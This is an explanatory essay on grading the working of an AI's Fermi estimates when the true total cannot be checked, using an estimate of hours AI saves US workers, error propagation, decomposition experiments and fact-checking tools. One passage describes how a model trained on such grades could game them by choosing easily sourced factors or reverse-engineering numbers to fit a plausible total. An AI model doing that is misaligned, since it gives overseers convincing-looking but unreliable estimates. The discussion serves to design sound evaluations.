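# Grading the Decomposition of an AI's Estimate When the Final Number Cannot Be Checked

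## What can be graded when the final number cannot be checked?

Fermi estimation produces a rough figure for a quantity that nobody has measured by splitting it into parts that are easier to guess or look up, then combining them. The method is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi (1901–1954), and the standard exercise, usually attributed to him, asks how many piano tuners work in Chicago. *The art of guessing* (2014), an article in the University of Cambridge mathematics magazine *Plus*, gives one solution. Chicago has about 2.7 million people. If each family has four people, there are 675,000 families, and if one family in twenty has a working piano, there are 33,750 pianos, each needing one tuning a year. A tuner who works fifty weeks a year, five days a week, can tune 1,000 pianos at four a day, so Chicago has work for about 34 tuners.

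The whole calculation is a decomposition. Its sub-quantities are the numbers that go into it, such as the population, the family size and the share of families with a piano, and its total is 34. Its structure is the formula that joins the sub-quantities, along with any assumptions the estimator makes about how they depend on each other. Structure is easy to overlook because it has no number attached. The Chicago formula assumes that there are exactly as many tuners as demand will support, as Plus points out. It also assumes that only families own pianos, which leaves out schools, churches and concert halls.

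The same total usually has several possible structures. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of how language models handle Fermi questions, used prompts for six of them. A model could start from a large known aggregate and scale down, or start from one person or object and multiply up. It could multiply a rate by a length of time, or work from physical dimensions, or adjust a familiar quantity of the same kind. The last prompt asked for a lower and an upper bound, estimated independently, and then their geometric midpoint, the square root of their product. (Bounds of 10 and 100 piano tuners would give about 32.)

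Plus concludes only that the true number lies somewhere between 10 and 100, so the estimate of 34 is meant to have the right order of magnitude, or factor of ten, rather than to be exact. Log error measures how far off an estimate is in orders of magnitude. It is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the true value, so a perfect estimate scores 0, an estimate ten times too high scores 1, and one ten times too low scores −1.

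Fermi made his most famous estimate on 16 July 1945, at the Trinity test of the first atomic bomb. He dropped small pieces of paper as the blast wave passed, and they shifted by about 2½ metres. From that, he estimated the explosion at ten thousand tons of TNT. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, he was off by a factor of 2. The instruments had measured about twenty thousand tons, so his log error was log₁₀(10,000 / 20,000), or −0.30.

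A second advantage of the logarithm is that, when the structure is a product, the log errors of the sub-quantities add up to the log error of the total. Doubling the share of Chicago families with pianos adds 0.30 to the log error. Doubling the number of tunings each tuner can manage subtracts 0.30, because that number is in the denominator. Someone who makes both mistakes still gets 34, because the errors cancel.

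Katz notes in *Fermi at Trinity* (2021) that neither Fermi nor the people who retold the story of his Trinity estimate appear to have explained how he got from the movement of the paper to the yield. A grader could therefore check his answer but not his working. By contrast, when an AI shows its arithmetic for a question whose answer cannot be checked, a grader can assess only the working.

### Why a total may have no answer key

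*How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), the paper that turned Fermi problems into a benchmark for AI, defines them as questions whose precise computation is "either impractical or impossible". This definition covers several quite different situations.

Sometimes the final number goes unchecked only because of the cost. A determined survey team could count Chicago's piano tuners, but nobody has a reason to pay for it. A grader with a thousand such questions could at least pay to settle a few of them and see how accurate the estimates were.

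A quantity in the far future, such as world electricity use in 2060, cannot be measured now, however large the budget. Its true value will eventually be known, but much too late to grade an estimate that someone needs today or to train the model that made it.

Counterfactual quantities are even harder to check, because waiting does not help either. If someone wrote a report with a word processor, nobody can observe how long that report would have taken without one. A randomised experiment can sometimes estimate an average effect by comparing people who had the tool with people who did not, but it cannot give the missing number for any particular person, and it needs people who are willing to go without the tool.

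The probability of a one-off event cannot be checked against a true value. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a certain treaty collapses by 2030. Whether or not it collapses, the outcome is compatible with 20%, as it would be with 10% or 40%. Over a large batch of forecasts, one can test calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right, by checking whether the events given a 20% chance happened about a fifth of the time. This tests the forecaster but doesn't show whether 20% was right for the treaty.

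Real questions often combine these. For example, the number of deaths a vaccine programme will prevent over thirty years is both in the future and counterfactual.

### Why this matters for training AI

Developers usually improve an AI system by scoring its output and adjusting the system towards higher scores. Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer, so it works only when a person or program can check that answer, as in arithmetic, chess and code that has to pass tests. Process supervision rewards the steps that led to the answer. Ought, a nonprofit research lab, argued for process supervision in 2022 and listed multi-decade forecasting, policy and institutional planning among the tasks for which outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather.

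People also very much want competent help with these tasks. If developers can train only where the answers are known, they should expect models that are excellent at questions with short feedback loops and of unknown quality at long-range ones. The unknown quality is arguably the more awkward problem, because a model will produce a figure for 2060 as readily as one for last year and state both with equal confidence.

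The proposal is to grade the decomposition but not the total. Whether that can work depends a good deal on what a decomposition looks like in detail.

### An estimate of the hours that AI saves

Suppose someone asks an AI how many hours of work AI saves US workers in a year, and it answers by multiplying four sub-quantities: the number of employed people, the share of them who use AI daily, the number of working days in a year, and the hours each user saves per day.

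160 million × 0.16 × 230 × 0.5 ≈ 2.9 billion hours

A grader can look up the employment figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives 163.6 million for October 2026 and 162.7 million for August, so 160 million is a rounded figure, about 2% low. Using the October figure raises the total to 3.0 billion. The log error is −0.01, which is too small to penalise.

The 0.16 is also correct. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which tracks AI use at work, reports that 16% of US employees used AI daily as of August 2026. However, the two sources cover slightly different groups. Gallup surveys adults who work for organisations, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts anyone aged 16 or over who did any paid work in the reference week, and includes the self-employed and some unpaid workers in family businesses. Multiplying the two numbers therefore applies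 Gallup's percentage to several million people outside the population it sampled.

Five days a week for 52 weeks is 260 working days, and public holidays, vacation and sick leave reduce that to about 230. According to the Bureau's October figures, about one in six employed people works part time, and some of them work fewer days. The average is therefore probably a bit lower than 230, but it can't be far off.

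That leaves the half hour, which represents the difference between how long people's work took with AI and how long the same work would have taken without it. The time without AI is a counterfactual.

The nearest published figure comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), a quarterly series from a national survey, which puts the saving at 2.17% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, reports that 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week. If users work the same hours as everyone else, they save about 5.5% of their work time. That is 1.9 hours of the 34.4-hour average week that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports for private payrolls, or a little under 0.4 hours a day. Half an hour a day is therefore a reasonable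 guess for someone who uses AI every day.

But Bick and colleagues asked people how many additional hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. The respondents had not observed this number, so they were guessing, as the AI is. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, participants overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, according to METR's May 2026 report on a survey of 349 technical workers.

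Averages are also a problem because the savings are so uneven. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 20,000 US workers and found that the 9% who claim to save eight or more hours a week account for more than half of all reported hours saved. The average therefore depends largely on the people who claim the largest savings. METR examined seven of its own respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect public output from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Two cases are a small sample, but they give some reason to doubt the largest claims.

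A February report, METR (2026), describes an attempt to measure by experiment how AI affects developers' speed. Developers listed tasks in advance, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI and compared the times. In early 2025 the tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a second round, begun that August with newer tools, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for returning developers and 4% less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR does not trust the second round because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without it. The experiment was therefore missing the tasks where AI would have saved the most time. METR thinks developers had probably become faster with AI than they were in early 2025, but regards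 its data as only very weak evidence of how much.

AI systems already produce estimates of this kind. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a study of 100,000 conversations in which Claude estimated how long people's tasks took with AI and how long they would have taken without it. Anthropic compared Claude's estimates with recorded times for a set of software engineering tasks and called the accuracy promising, but most occupations have no such records.

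### Three checks and two uses

A grader who will never learn the true number of hours can still ask a good deal about those 2.9 billion.

One check is to compare each sub-quantity with a published or measured reference value and mark down any that are off by more than they should be. This quickly settles the 160 million and the 0.16 and nearly settles the 230, but it does not settle the half hour.

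Sensitivity analysis shows how much the stall matters. The grader varies each sub-quantity across its plausible range to see how the total changes. Changing the employment figure from 160 million to 163.6 million changes the total by 2%. If the daily saving could plausibly range from six minutes to an hour, the total ranges from 0.6 billion to 5.9 billion. Nearly all of the uncertainty therefore comes from the daily saving. It has the largest variance share, which is the fraction of the total's uncertainty, on the log scale, that comes from a single part. Without knowing the true total, a grader can see that effort was misplaced in an answer with three paragraphs on the employment statistics and half a line on the half-hour saving.

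The remaining structural check is whether the formula computes what the question asked for. This formula omits any savings from people who use AI regularly but not daily. Gallup found that 32% of employees use AI at least a few times a week, and half of those, 16% of employees, don't use it daily. A subtler problem is what counts as time saved. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't that important to the project. If nobody would have built it without AI, it is doubtful that anyone saved those hours. A grader who only compares the four numbers with published ones would miss both problems.

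Someone could use a grade made up of these checks as a one-off evaluation, to decide how much to rely on an estimate or to choose between two models. The models have had no chance to adapt to the marking scheme, so the grade only needs to correlate reasonably well with accuracy.

A grade that works well enough for evaluating a model may work badly as a training reward, because training pushes the model towards whatever earns marks, whether or not it improves the estimate. The model might learn to pick sub-quantities that are easy to look up, even when the question calls for different ones. It might also learn to settle on a plausible total and then choose numbers that multiply to it.

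### Sound working and accurate totals

Whatever the use, the grade is for the working, but people want an accurate total. The working can be sound when the total is wrong, and the reverse, so there are four possible cases.

Suppose first that the true figure is 2.9 billion hours. An AI that fills the gap for occasional users, defends its half hour with the survey evidence, gives a wide range and gets a total near 2.9 billion has sound working and an accurate total. A second AI misreads Gallup and enters 0.32 as the share using AI daily, then enters a saving of a quarter of an hour without giving a reason. Its total is also 2.9 billion, because the first input is twice what it should be and the second is half. Outcome supervision would give it full marks because the total is accurate, even though the working is unsound. A third AI enters 0.53, Gallup's figure for everyone who uses AI at least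 a few times a year, and keeps the half hour. It arrives at 9.8 billion, a log error of 0.52. Both its working and its total are bad, and comparing the total with the reference figure would reveal the mistake.

Sound working can still produce an inaccurate total, which is a problem for grading. Suppose that people badly overestimate how much time AI saves them, and that the true saving is six minutes a day. An AI could take every sub-quantity from the best available source, structure the estimate sensibly, acknowledge that the daily saving is the weak point, and still give a total about five times too high, a log error of 0.7. A grader relying on the same surveys would give it a high mark.

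The usefulness of a grade for the working depends on how common the two mismatched cases are. We can't learn this from the hours-saved question, because nobody will ever find out which of the four cases its answer belongs to. Instead, someone has to set questions with known answers, grade the working without looking at those answers, and then check how often the grades match the accuracy of the final numbers.

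## Does breaking a quantity into parts make the estimate more accurate?

Howard Raiffa, a founder of decision analysis, wrote in 1968 that the spirit of the field was to "divide and conquer" by splitting a hard problem into easier ones, thinking clearly about those, and combining the results. Fermi estimation uses the same approach. If splitting a quantity into parts makes estimates more accurate, a grader might reasonably give an AI some credit just for doing so. Whether it does depends partly on algebra and partly on how well people and models guess the parts.

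### How errors combine in a product

Log errors add up in a product, as they did for the piano tuners. If the total is the product of n sub-quantities, and eᵢ is the log error of the i-th one, the log error of the total is

e = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

Imagine repeating the estimate many times. Each eᵢ then has an average, which is its bias, and a variance around that average. The biases add up. So do the variances, but with an extra term for every pair of errors that tend to move together:

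Var(e) = Σ Var(eᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)

The second sum runs over all pairs of sub-quantities. The covariance of a pair is positive if the two errors tend to have the same sign, negative if they tend to have opposite signs, and zero if they are unrelated.

*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) illustrates the danger with two parts that are each 20% too high. Their product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If one part were 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product would be only 4% too low. The two parts of the hours-saved estimate could both be too high, since the share of daily users and the saving per day both rely on workers' survey answers. If workers exaggerate both by 20%, the estimate will be 2.9 billion hours when the true figure is 2.0 billion, although neither input looks far off.

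If n unbiased, independent parts each have a typical log error of s, the total has a typical log error of s√n. With four such parts, the decomposition is more accurate than a direct guess at the total only if each part is less than half as uncertain as that guess. If the four errors are perfectly correlated, the total's error is 4s, and each part has to be less than a quarter as uncertain. For example, four parts that are each typically off by a factor of 1.2 give a total that is typically off by a factor of 1.44 if the errors are independent and 2.07 if they are perfectly correlated.

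Any gain in accuracy from decomposition has to come from the parts being easier to estimate than the whole. People often defend decomposition by saying that errors cancel, but independent errors cancel only partly, so the total's error still grows with √n, where n is the number of parts. Multiplying more guesses together never makes the total more reliable than the guesses themselves, unless their errors happen to offset each other.

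*Introduction to Fermi estimates*, a set of notes from a summer-camp class, sketches a proof that decomposition beats guessing. It uses the same √n, but assumes that the typical log error of any guess is proportional to the logarithm of the quantity. Suppose the error is a tenth of the logarithm. Someone guessing a quantity of one billion directly has a typical log error of 0.9, a factor of 8. If the quantity is the product of three parts of about a thousand each, every part has an error of 0.3, and the total has an error of 0.52, a factor of 3.3. (If the three errors move in lockstep, the total's error is 0.9 again and the advantage disappears.)

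The assumption can't be right as it stands, because the logarithm of a quantity depends on the unit. A distance in metres has three more digits than the same distance in kilometres, and it would be strange if that alone made everyone's guess worse. MacGregor and Armstrong ran into the same difficulty with the distance from New York to San Francisco, which can be expressed in miles or inches. The underlying idea may still be partly right. Most people have little sense of how large a billion is, so they might estimate better by working from smaller, more familiar numbers.

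### Experiments with people

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested the idea on 151 students at the Wharton School. They randomly split each class in two. One half answered direct questions, such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. The other half estimated the parts: the US population, the size of an average family, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the packs each Polaroid owner used, and the share of packs that were colour. The score was the error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. A ratio of 5 means the estimate was five times too high or too low.

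Three groups of students answered three to five questions each, which gave 13 comparisons. The students who estimated parts had a lower median error ratio than those who guessed directly in 11 comparisons, tied in one, and did slightly worse in one. Estimating parts helped most on the questions students knew little about. Direct guesses at the number of US families were already within a factor of 1.4, so there was little room for improvement. For pounds of tobacco produced, the error ratio fell from 103 to 2.1 in one group, but only from 18 to 7.4 and from 9.0 to 5.7 in the other two.

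The hardest question was how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia high schools had sent in for a radio contest. Direct guesses were off by a median factor of 831 in one group and 351 in the other. Decomposed guesses were closer, but still off by factors of 148 and 185. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, the published article misprinted the answer as 66.5 billion postcards, a thousand times too many, and other papers repeated the figure without anyone questioning it. Academics also seem to have little feel for numbers this large.

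Unlike an AI, these students were given a structure. Two of the researchers and another professor had written the decompositions, deliberately choosing parts about which people would have good general information. In an additional test, 11 students who made their own decompositions did worse on both problems than 11 who received one, though the differences were not statistically significant.

MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a similar experiment with 16 problems in 1988, which MacGregor and Armstrong later reanalysed. Six of the problems had answers of more than seven digits, and people disagreed widely about them. On those six, direct estimates were typically off by a factor of 99 and decomposed estimates by a factor of 3.0. On five problems with smaller answers, where people roughly agreed, direct estimates were more accurate, typically off by a factor of 1.8 compared with 2.3 for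 decomposed estimates.

MacGregor and Armstrong had drawn the line between the two sets with the data already in hand, so they ran a new experiment. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper in Oregon and randomly assigned them to direct or decomposed versions of ten problems, which yielded 1,078 estimates. These are the typical error ratios they found:

| Problem | True value | Direct | Decomposed |
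|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
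| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition helped on five of the six large quantities and hurt on three of the four small ones. The paper reports a roughly 20-fold improvement in accuracy for large quantities, but that figure comes from subtracting one error ratio from the other. On the log scale, the median gain is 0.53, or a factor of 3.4. Only five of the ten differences were statistically significant: the gains for the coin, the area, the accidents and the wheat, and the loss for the immigrants. The pattern is therefore real, but much less consistent than the rule "decompose when the number is big" implies.

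In the immigrants problem, multiplying the parts made the estimates worse, as the algebra predicts, because people's guesses at each part varied as widely as their guesses at the total. The middle half of the direct guesses covered one power of ten, while the middle half of the decomposed totals covered 2.1. The decomposition also required people to estimate the population of the US, which they misjudged by a median factor of about 2, to reach a number in the low thousands. In the wheat problem, the parts were easier to estimate than the total, and decomposition narrowed the middle half of the estimates from 3.3 powers of ten to 0.9.

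Decomposition made people only slightly better at judging how accurate their estimates were. Those who guessed directly gave themselves, on average, a 38.9% chance of being within 10% of the truth, but only 10.9% of their answers were that close. Those who decomposed gave themselves a 32.6% chance, and 9.0% of their answers were that close. Their calibration was slightly better because they were less confident, as their answers were within 10% of the truth no more often.

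Two studies from 1993 looked at decomposition when people give a probability distribution for a quantity instead of a single figure. MacGregor and Armstrong cite one, by Hora, Dodd and Hora, as support because decomposition gave more accurate estimates for three quantities of at least eight digits. In the other, *Divide and Conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993), participants reported that the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. This is weak evidence by itself, because people can find a part easy to estimate when it is familiar and still get it badly wrong, as people in Oregon did with the US population.

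There is little other evidence that decomposition improves accuracy. *Fermi problems as tools for understanding number generation and Benford's law* gave people the same questions with and without sub-questions and found no gain in accuracy. A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, quoted in the forum post *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, found that researchers had rarely compared decomposed forecasts with a control group, and that many proposed methods rested on "an act of faith". A commenter on the post argues that someone who answers six questions about Polaroid film probably thinks for longer than someone who answers one, so some of the benefit may come from the extra effort.

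### Sums and averages are safer than products

All of these experiments combined the parts mainly by multiplying. Other ways of combining parts can reduce the error. If a company's sales are the sum of sales in four regions of equal size, and each regional estimate has an independent error of 20%, the total has a typical error of 10%. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review of the method, warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors and recommends decomposing only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the target.

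Probabilities can go either way. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived the random error of a decomposed probability from the properties of the judgements that go into it, and compared it with the error of judging the probability directly. A simple case shows how such a comparison works. To estimate the chance that a treaty collapses, a forecaster might consider whether the government will change first. Let p be the probability of a change, a the probability of collapse if the government changes, and b the probability if it does not. Then

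P(collapse) = p × a + (1 − p) × b

For small independent errors, the variance of the result is approximately

p² Var(a) + (1 − p)² Var(b) + (a − b)² Var(p)

Suppose p is 0.5, a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, so the answer is 0.2, and the forecaster's estimate of any probability has a typical error of 10 percentage points. The decomposed answer then has a typical error of about 7 points. Splitting the question helped, even though no part was easier to estimate than the whole, because the formula averages a and b, which reduces noise. But if a were 0.9 and b were 0.1, an error in p would matter much more, and the decomposed answer would be slightly less accurate than a direct one.

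In two experiments reported in *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996), graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or through conditional probabilities that the researchers then combined. Combining the conditional probabilities gave more accurate answers, and more consistent ones when students repeated the questionnaire. Kleinmuntz and colleagues attribute the gain to a reduction in random error.

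Forecasters also use a different decomposition for the probability of an event that requires every step in a series to happen. They multiply the probabilities of the steps, each given the ones before it. As in any product, errors in the same direction compound. If five steps each have a true probability of 0.9 and the forecaster puts each at 0.8, the answer is 0.33 when it should be 0.59. Critics argue that this method reliably makes events look less likely than they are.

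### Telling a language model to decompose

When a model breaks an estimate into parts, the decomposition might make the estimate more accurate, or the model might have produced much the same number without it. Researchers can test this by asking a model the same questions with different prompts.

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 yes-or-no forecasting questions. With the control prompt, they asked the model only for a probability. With the Fermi prompt, they asked it to identify the main factors influencing the outcome, estimate each from general knowledge, and combine the estimates. They graded the forecasts by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of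 0.25.

The Fermi prompt made the score worse by 0.008, and a prompt to decompose the event made it worse by 0.007. A prompt to divide the time before the deadline into periods improved it by 0.008. None of these differences was statistically significant. The Fermi prompt made the models' forecasts more confident but no more accurate. They were on average 17.2 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the control.

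However, yes-or-no questions about the next few weeks are very different from estimating how many hours AI saves. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* is a closer comparison because it used Fermi questions with known numerical answers. Six small models answered under two prompts. One asked for an order-of-magnitude estimate with step-by-step reasoning. The other asked the model to break the quantity into a short chain of factors, give each a rough value and a unit, and track powers of ten carefully. The second prompt reduced the average size of the log error by 0.20, from a very poor 2.53. Most of the gain came from the three weakest models. The gain in each of the other three was between 0.06 and 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

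Even this modest gain is hard to attribute to the decomposition. Both prompts asked for the final number before the reasoning, and the models' thinking modes were off, so each model gave its total before writing down any factors. The written multiplication therefore could not have improved that total. The second prompt may have helped by warning about units and powers of ten, or by changing how the model arrived at its first guess.

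In another part of the study, a mixed group of five models had to list their factors, and a calculator multiplied the factors to produce the estimate. In the baseline, the models were also told to decompose the quantity but could state the total first. Compared with this baseline, the error of the combined estimates rose by 0.54, and the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The models' immediate guesses were thus more accurate than the products of their own factors. The variance among answers to the same question also rose, from 4.0 to 10.6, as expected when multiplying several uncertain numbers. Adding a fixed list of reference constants, such as the world's population and the density of water, increased the error by a further 0.28.

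The calculator test allowed only multiplication and division, so a model could not add the pianos in homes to those in schools, for example. About 7% of the answers were unusable. Despite these limitations, removing the arithmetic should have helped if arithmetic had been the main problem, and it did not. The models were choosing the wrong factors or giving them the wrong values.

One finding suggests that decomposition could help a model estimate very large or very small quantities. All 15 models in the main part of the study tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, with the typical model switching from one to the other at around two million. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to make the same errors, by shifting an unfamiliar number towards one that looked more reasonable. A model could avoid this bias by building its estimate from parts it knew well.

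These were small open models that answered without extended thinking. Frontier models in late 2026 reason at length before answering and often split up a quantity unprompted, so asking them to decompose it may change little. A more informative test would compare the total such a model reaches through reasoning with the number it gives when it must answer immediately.

### No marks for splitting

A grader should therefore give no credit for the mere presence of a decomposition or for the number of steps in it. Decomposition can turn a hopeless guess into a fairly good one, as it did for car accidents, or make a mediocre guess ten times worse, as it did for Argentine immigrants, even though the two answers would have looked equally methodical.

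The hours-saved estimate deserves credit for splitting the question, because few people could guess the total directly to within a factor of ten, while three of its four parts have been measured or can be roughly worked out from a calendar. Suppose the AI now replaces the half hour saved each day with three tasks a day and ten minutes saved on each. This improves the estimate only if the AI knows the number of tasks and the minutes per task better, taken together, than it knew the half hour. If each is as uncertain as the half hour was, and their errors are independent, the typical log error of the daily saving rises by 41%. The extra detail would still earn marks under a scheme that gives a point for every explained factor.

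## How are sub-quantities checked against known figures?

If a grader gives no marks for the number of factors, the marks have to depend on whether the factors are right. For each sub-quantity, the grader writes down exactly what it measures and looks for a published figure. The grader then decides whether the two measure the same thing, which is the source of most difficulties, and scores the AI's value by how far it is from the published figure.

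### Finding a figure that measures the same thing

Checking a figure such as 0.16 requires its unit, date, place and definition, some of which the AI may have left implicit. In the hours-saved estimate, 0.16 is a fraction of people, applies to the United States in 2026, and counts those who use AI every day in their jobs. The AI multiplies it by 160 million employed people, so it has to be a share of all employed people, whatever label the AI gives it.

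A search for "uses AI daily" turns up several figures. Gallup reports 16% for August 2026. Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* gives 38%, based on the site's own survey of 2,078 US workers. Chance can't explain the 22-point gap, because a random sample of that size has a margin of error of only about 2 points. The two surveys must have reached different kinds of people or asked different questions. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling and publishes its definitions, so its figure is the better reference.

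A third figure, the 39.2% on the FRED Blog, is close to 38% but counts everyone who used generative AI for work in the previous week. It also matters that this figure covers only generative AI. In Pew survey data quoted in Brookings' *How are Americans using AI*, 57% of adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, but only 33% had ever used a chatbot. Surveys of companies also disagree, and the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes most of the disagreement to how they measure adoption.

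Two numbers can also agree without measuring the same thing. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62% of people used generative AI in May 2026, and about a quarter of those users did so every day. Multiplying the two gives 15.5%, almost exactly Gallup's figure. But the Stanford numbers include personal use, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe every evening counts as a daily user. If an AI got its 0.16 this way, the number would be right only by coincidence.

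The best available figure often matches the sub-quantity only partly. Gallup's survey, for example, leaves out the self-employed. The grader can work out how much the mismatch could matter. Suppose a tenth of employed people fall outside Gallup's population. If none of them use AI daily, the overall share is 14.4%, and if they use it daily at twice the rate of everyone else, it is 17.6%. The log error is at most about 0.05 in either case, so the grader can accept the figure and ask only that the AI mention the difference.

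Dates matter more for AI use at work because it is rising quickly. Gallup's Andy Kemp reported daily use of 10% for August 2025 in *AI Use at Work Rises* and 13% for February 2026 in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. A year-old figure is too low by a factor of 1.6, even if it comes from the right survey and uses the right definition.

### Scoring the gap

The simplest rule is to pass any sub-quantity within a set tolerance of the reference figure, but the tolerance has to be explicit. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) used two language models to judge claims about statistical tables and found that one of them, Llama 3.3, often called a claim false if it involved any rounding. The prompt had to be rewritten to allow for rounding. A judge like that would fail the AI for writing 160 million when the Bureau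 of Labor Statistics has 163.6 million.

Pass or fail treats a near miss and a wild error alike, and log error does not. Kalyan and colleagues turned log error into a mark for their Fermi benchmark, following science olympiads, which take off a third of the points for each order of magnitude. If e is the log error,

score = max(0, 1 − |e| / 3)

The table applies both rules to some answers an AI might give for the share of daily users, with 0.16 as the reference figure.

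| Answer | Possible source | Within 10%? | Log error | Olympiad-style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Rounding | Yes | −0.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | Gallup, a year earlier | No | −0.20 | 0.93 |
| 0.38 | Founder Reports | No | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| 16 | A percentage entered as a fraction | No | 2.00 | 0.33 |

The olympiad scale is much too lenient for this purpose. Entering 0.38 raises the total from 2.9 to 7.0 billion hours but lowers the score by only an eighth of the full mark. Kalyan and colleagues designed the scale for totals that nobody can know precisely, whereas anyone can look up a survey result. A grader could keep the formula but replace the 3 with 0.3, so that an error of about a factor of 2 scores zero. The year-old figure would then score 0.32, and the Founder Reports figure would score zero.

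Both rules ignore how sure the AI was. If it gives a range, the grader can use a proper scoring rule, which is one that gives the best expected score to someone who states their honest beliefs. Passing any range that contains the reference figure would not be proper, because the AI could always answer "between 0 and 1". For a 90% interval from l to u, a standard proper rule, here on the log scale, is

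penalty = log₁₀(u / l) + 20 × d

where d is the distance, also on the log scale, by which the reference figure falls outside the interval. It is zero if the figure is inside.

An AI that answers 0.14 to 0.18 gets a penalty of 0.11, all of it for the interval's width. One that hedges with 0.05 to 0.50 gets 1.0. One that has read Founder Reports and confidently answers 0.36 to 0.40 gets 7.1, because it missed by 0.35 and the rule multiplies the miss by 20.

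The factor of 20 gives the AI a reason to report its interval honestly. Raising the upper limit slightly always adds the extra width to the penalty, but it removes 20 times as much whenever the truth lies above the limit. Raising the limit therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of that is more than one in 20. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so the best interval leaves 5% on each side, as a 90% interval should.

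### What fact-checking software can do

A person can check four numbers this way, but grading thousands of estimates requires software. Researchers have been building similar software to measure how often language models make things up.

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information, and calculated the percentage that Wikipedia supported. Biographies written by ChatGPT scored 58%. The researchers assumed that nobody could dispute whether the source supported a fact, that all facts were equally important, and that the source did not contradict itself. They chose biographies because these assumptions more or less hold there. The assumptions hold less well for estimates, because the surveys of AI use contradict each other and an error in the half hour saved per day would matter far more than rounding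 the employment figure.

Min and colleagues automated the method with an error rate below 2%, but this was the error in the overall percentage, where mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Flipping a coin for every fact would have given InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, a score of about 50%, only 7.5 points from its true score of 42.5%. A grader with four sub-quantities needs each verdict to be right.

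SAFE (2024) replaced Wikipedia with repeated Google searches, which made the method usable on almost any topic. VeriScore (2024) kept the searches but tried to extract only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. Two studies from 2026 show how reliable these tools are.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared VeriScore with two human annotators on 300 claims. Where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It gives a true claim the same label as a false one if its search finds no support. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the wider web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points.

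*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE and VeriScore on harder claims, taken from research reports that AI systems had written. SAFE judged 55.9% of them correctly and VeriScore 52.5%. Going by the paper's counts, about 59% of the claims were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have scored higher than both. The paper's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them, while the older tools rely on search snippets. It reached 83.4%, or 87.2% with GPT-5. With the older GPT-4.1, it cost an estimated $1.16 per claim, which is affordable for a one-off evaluation but expensive for training, where a developer might need millions of verdicts. Checking claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

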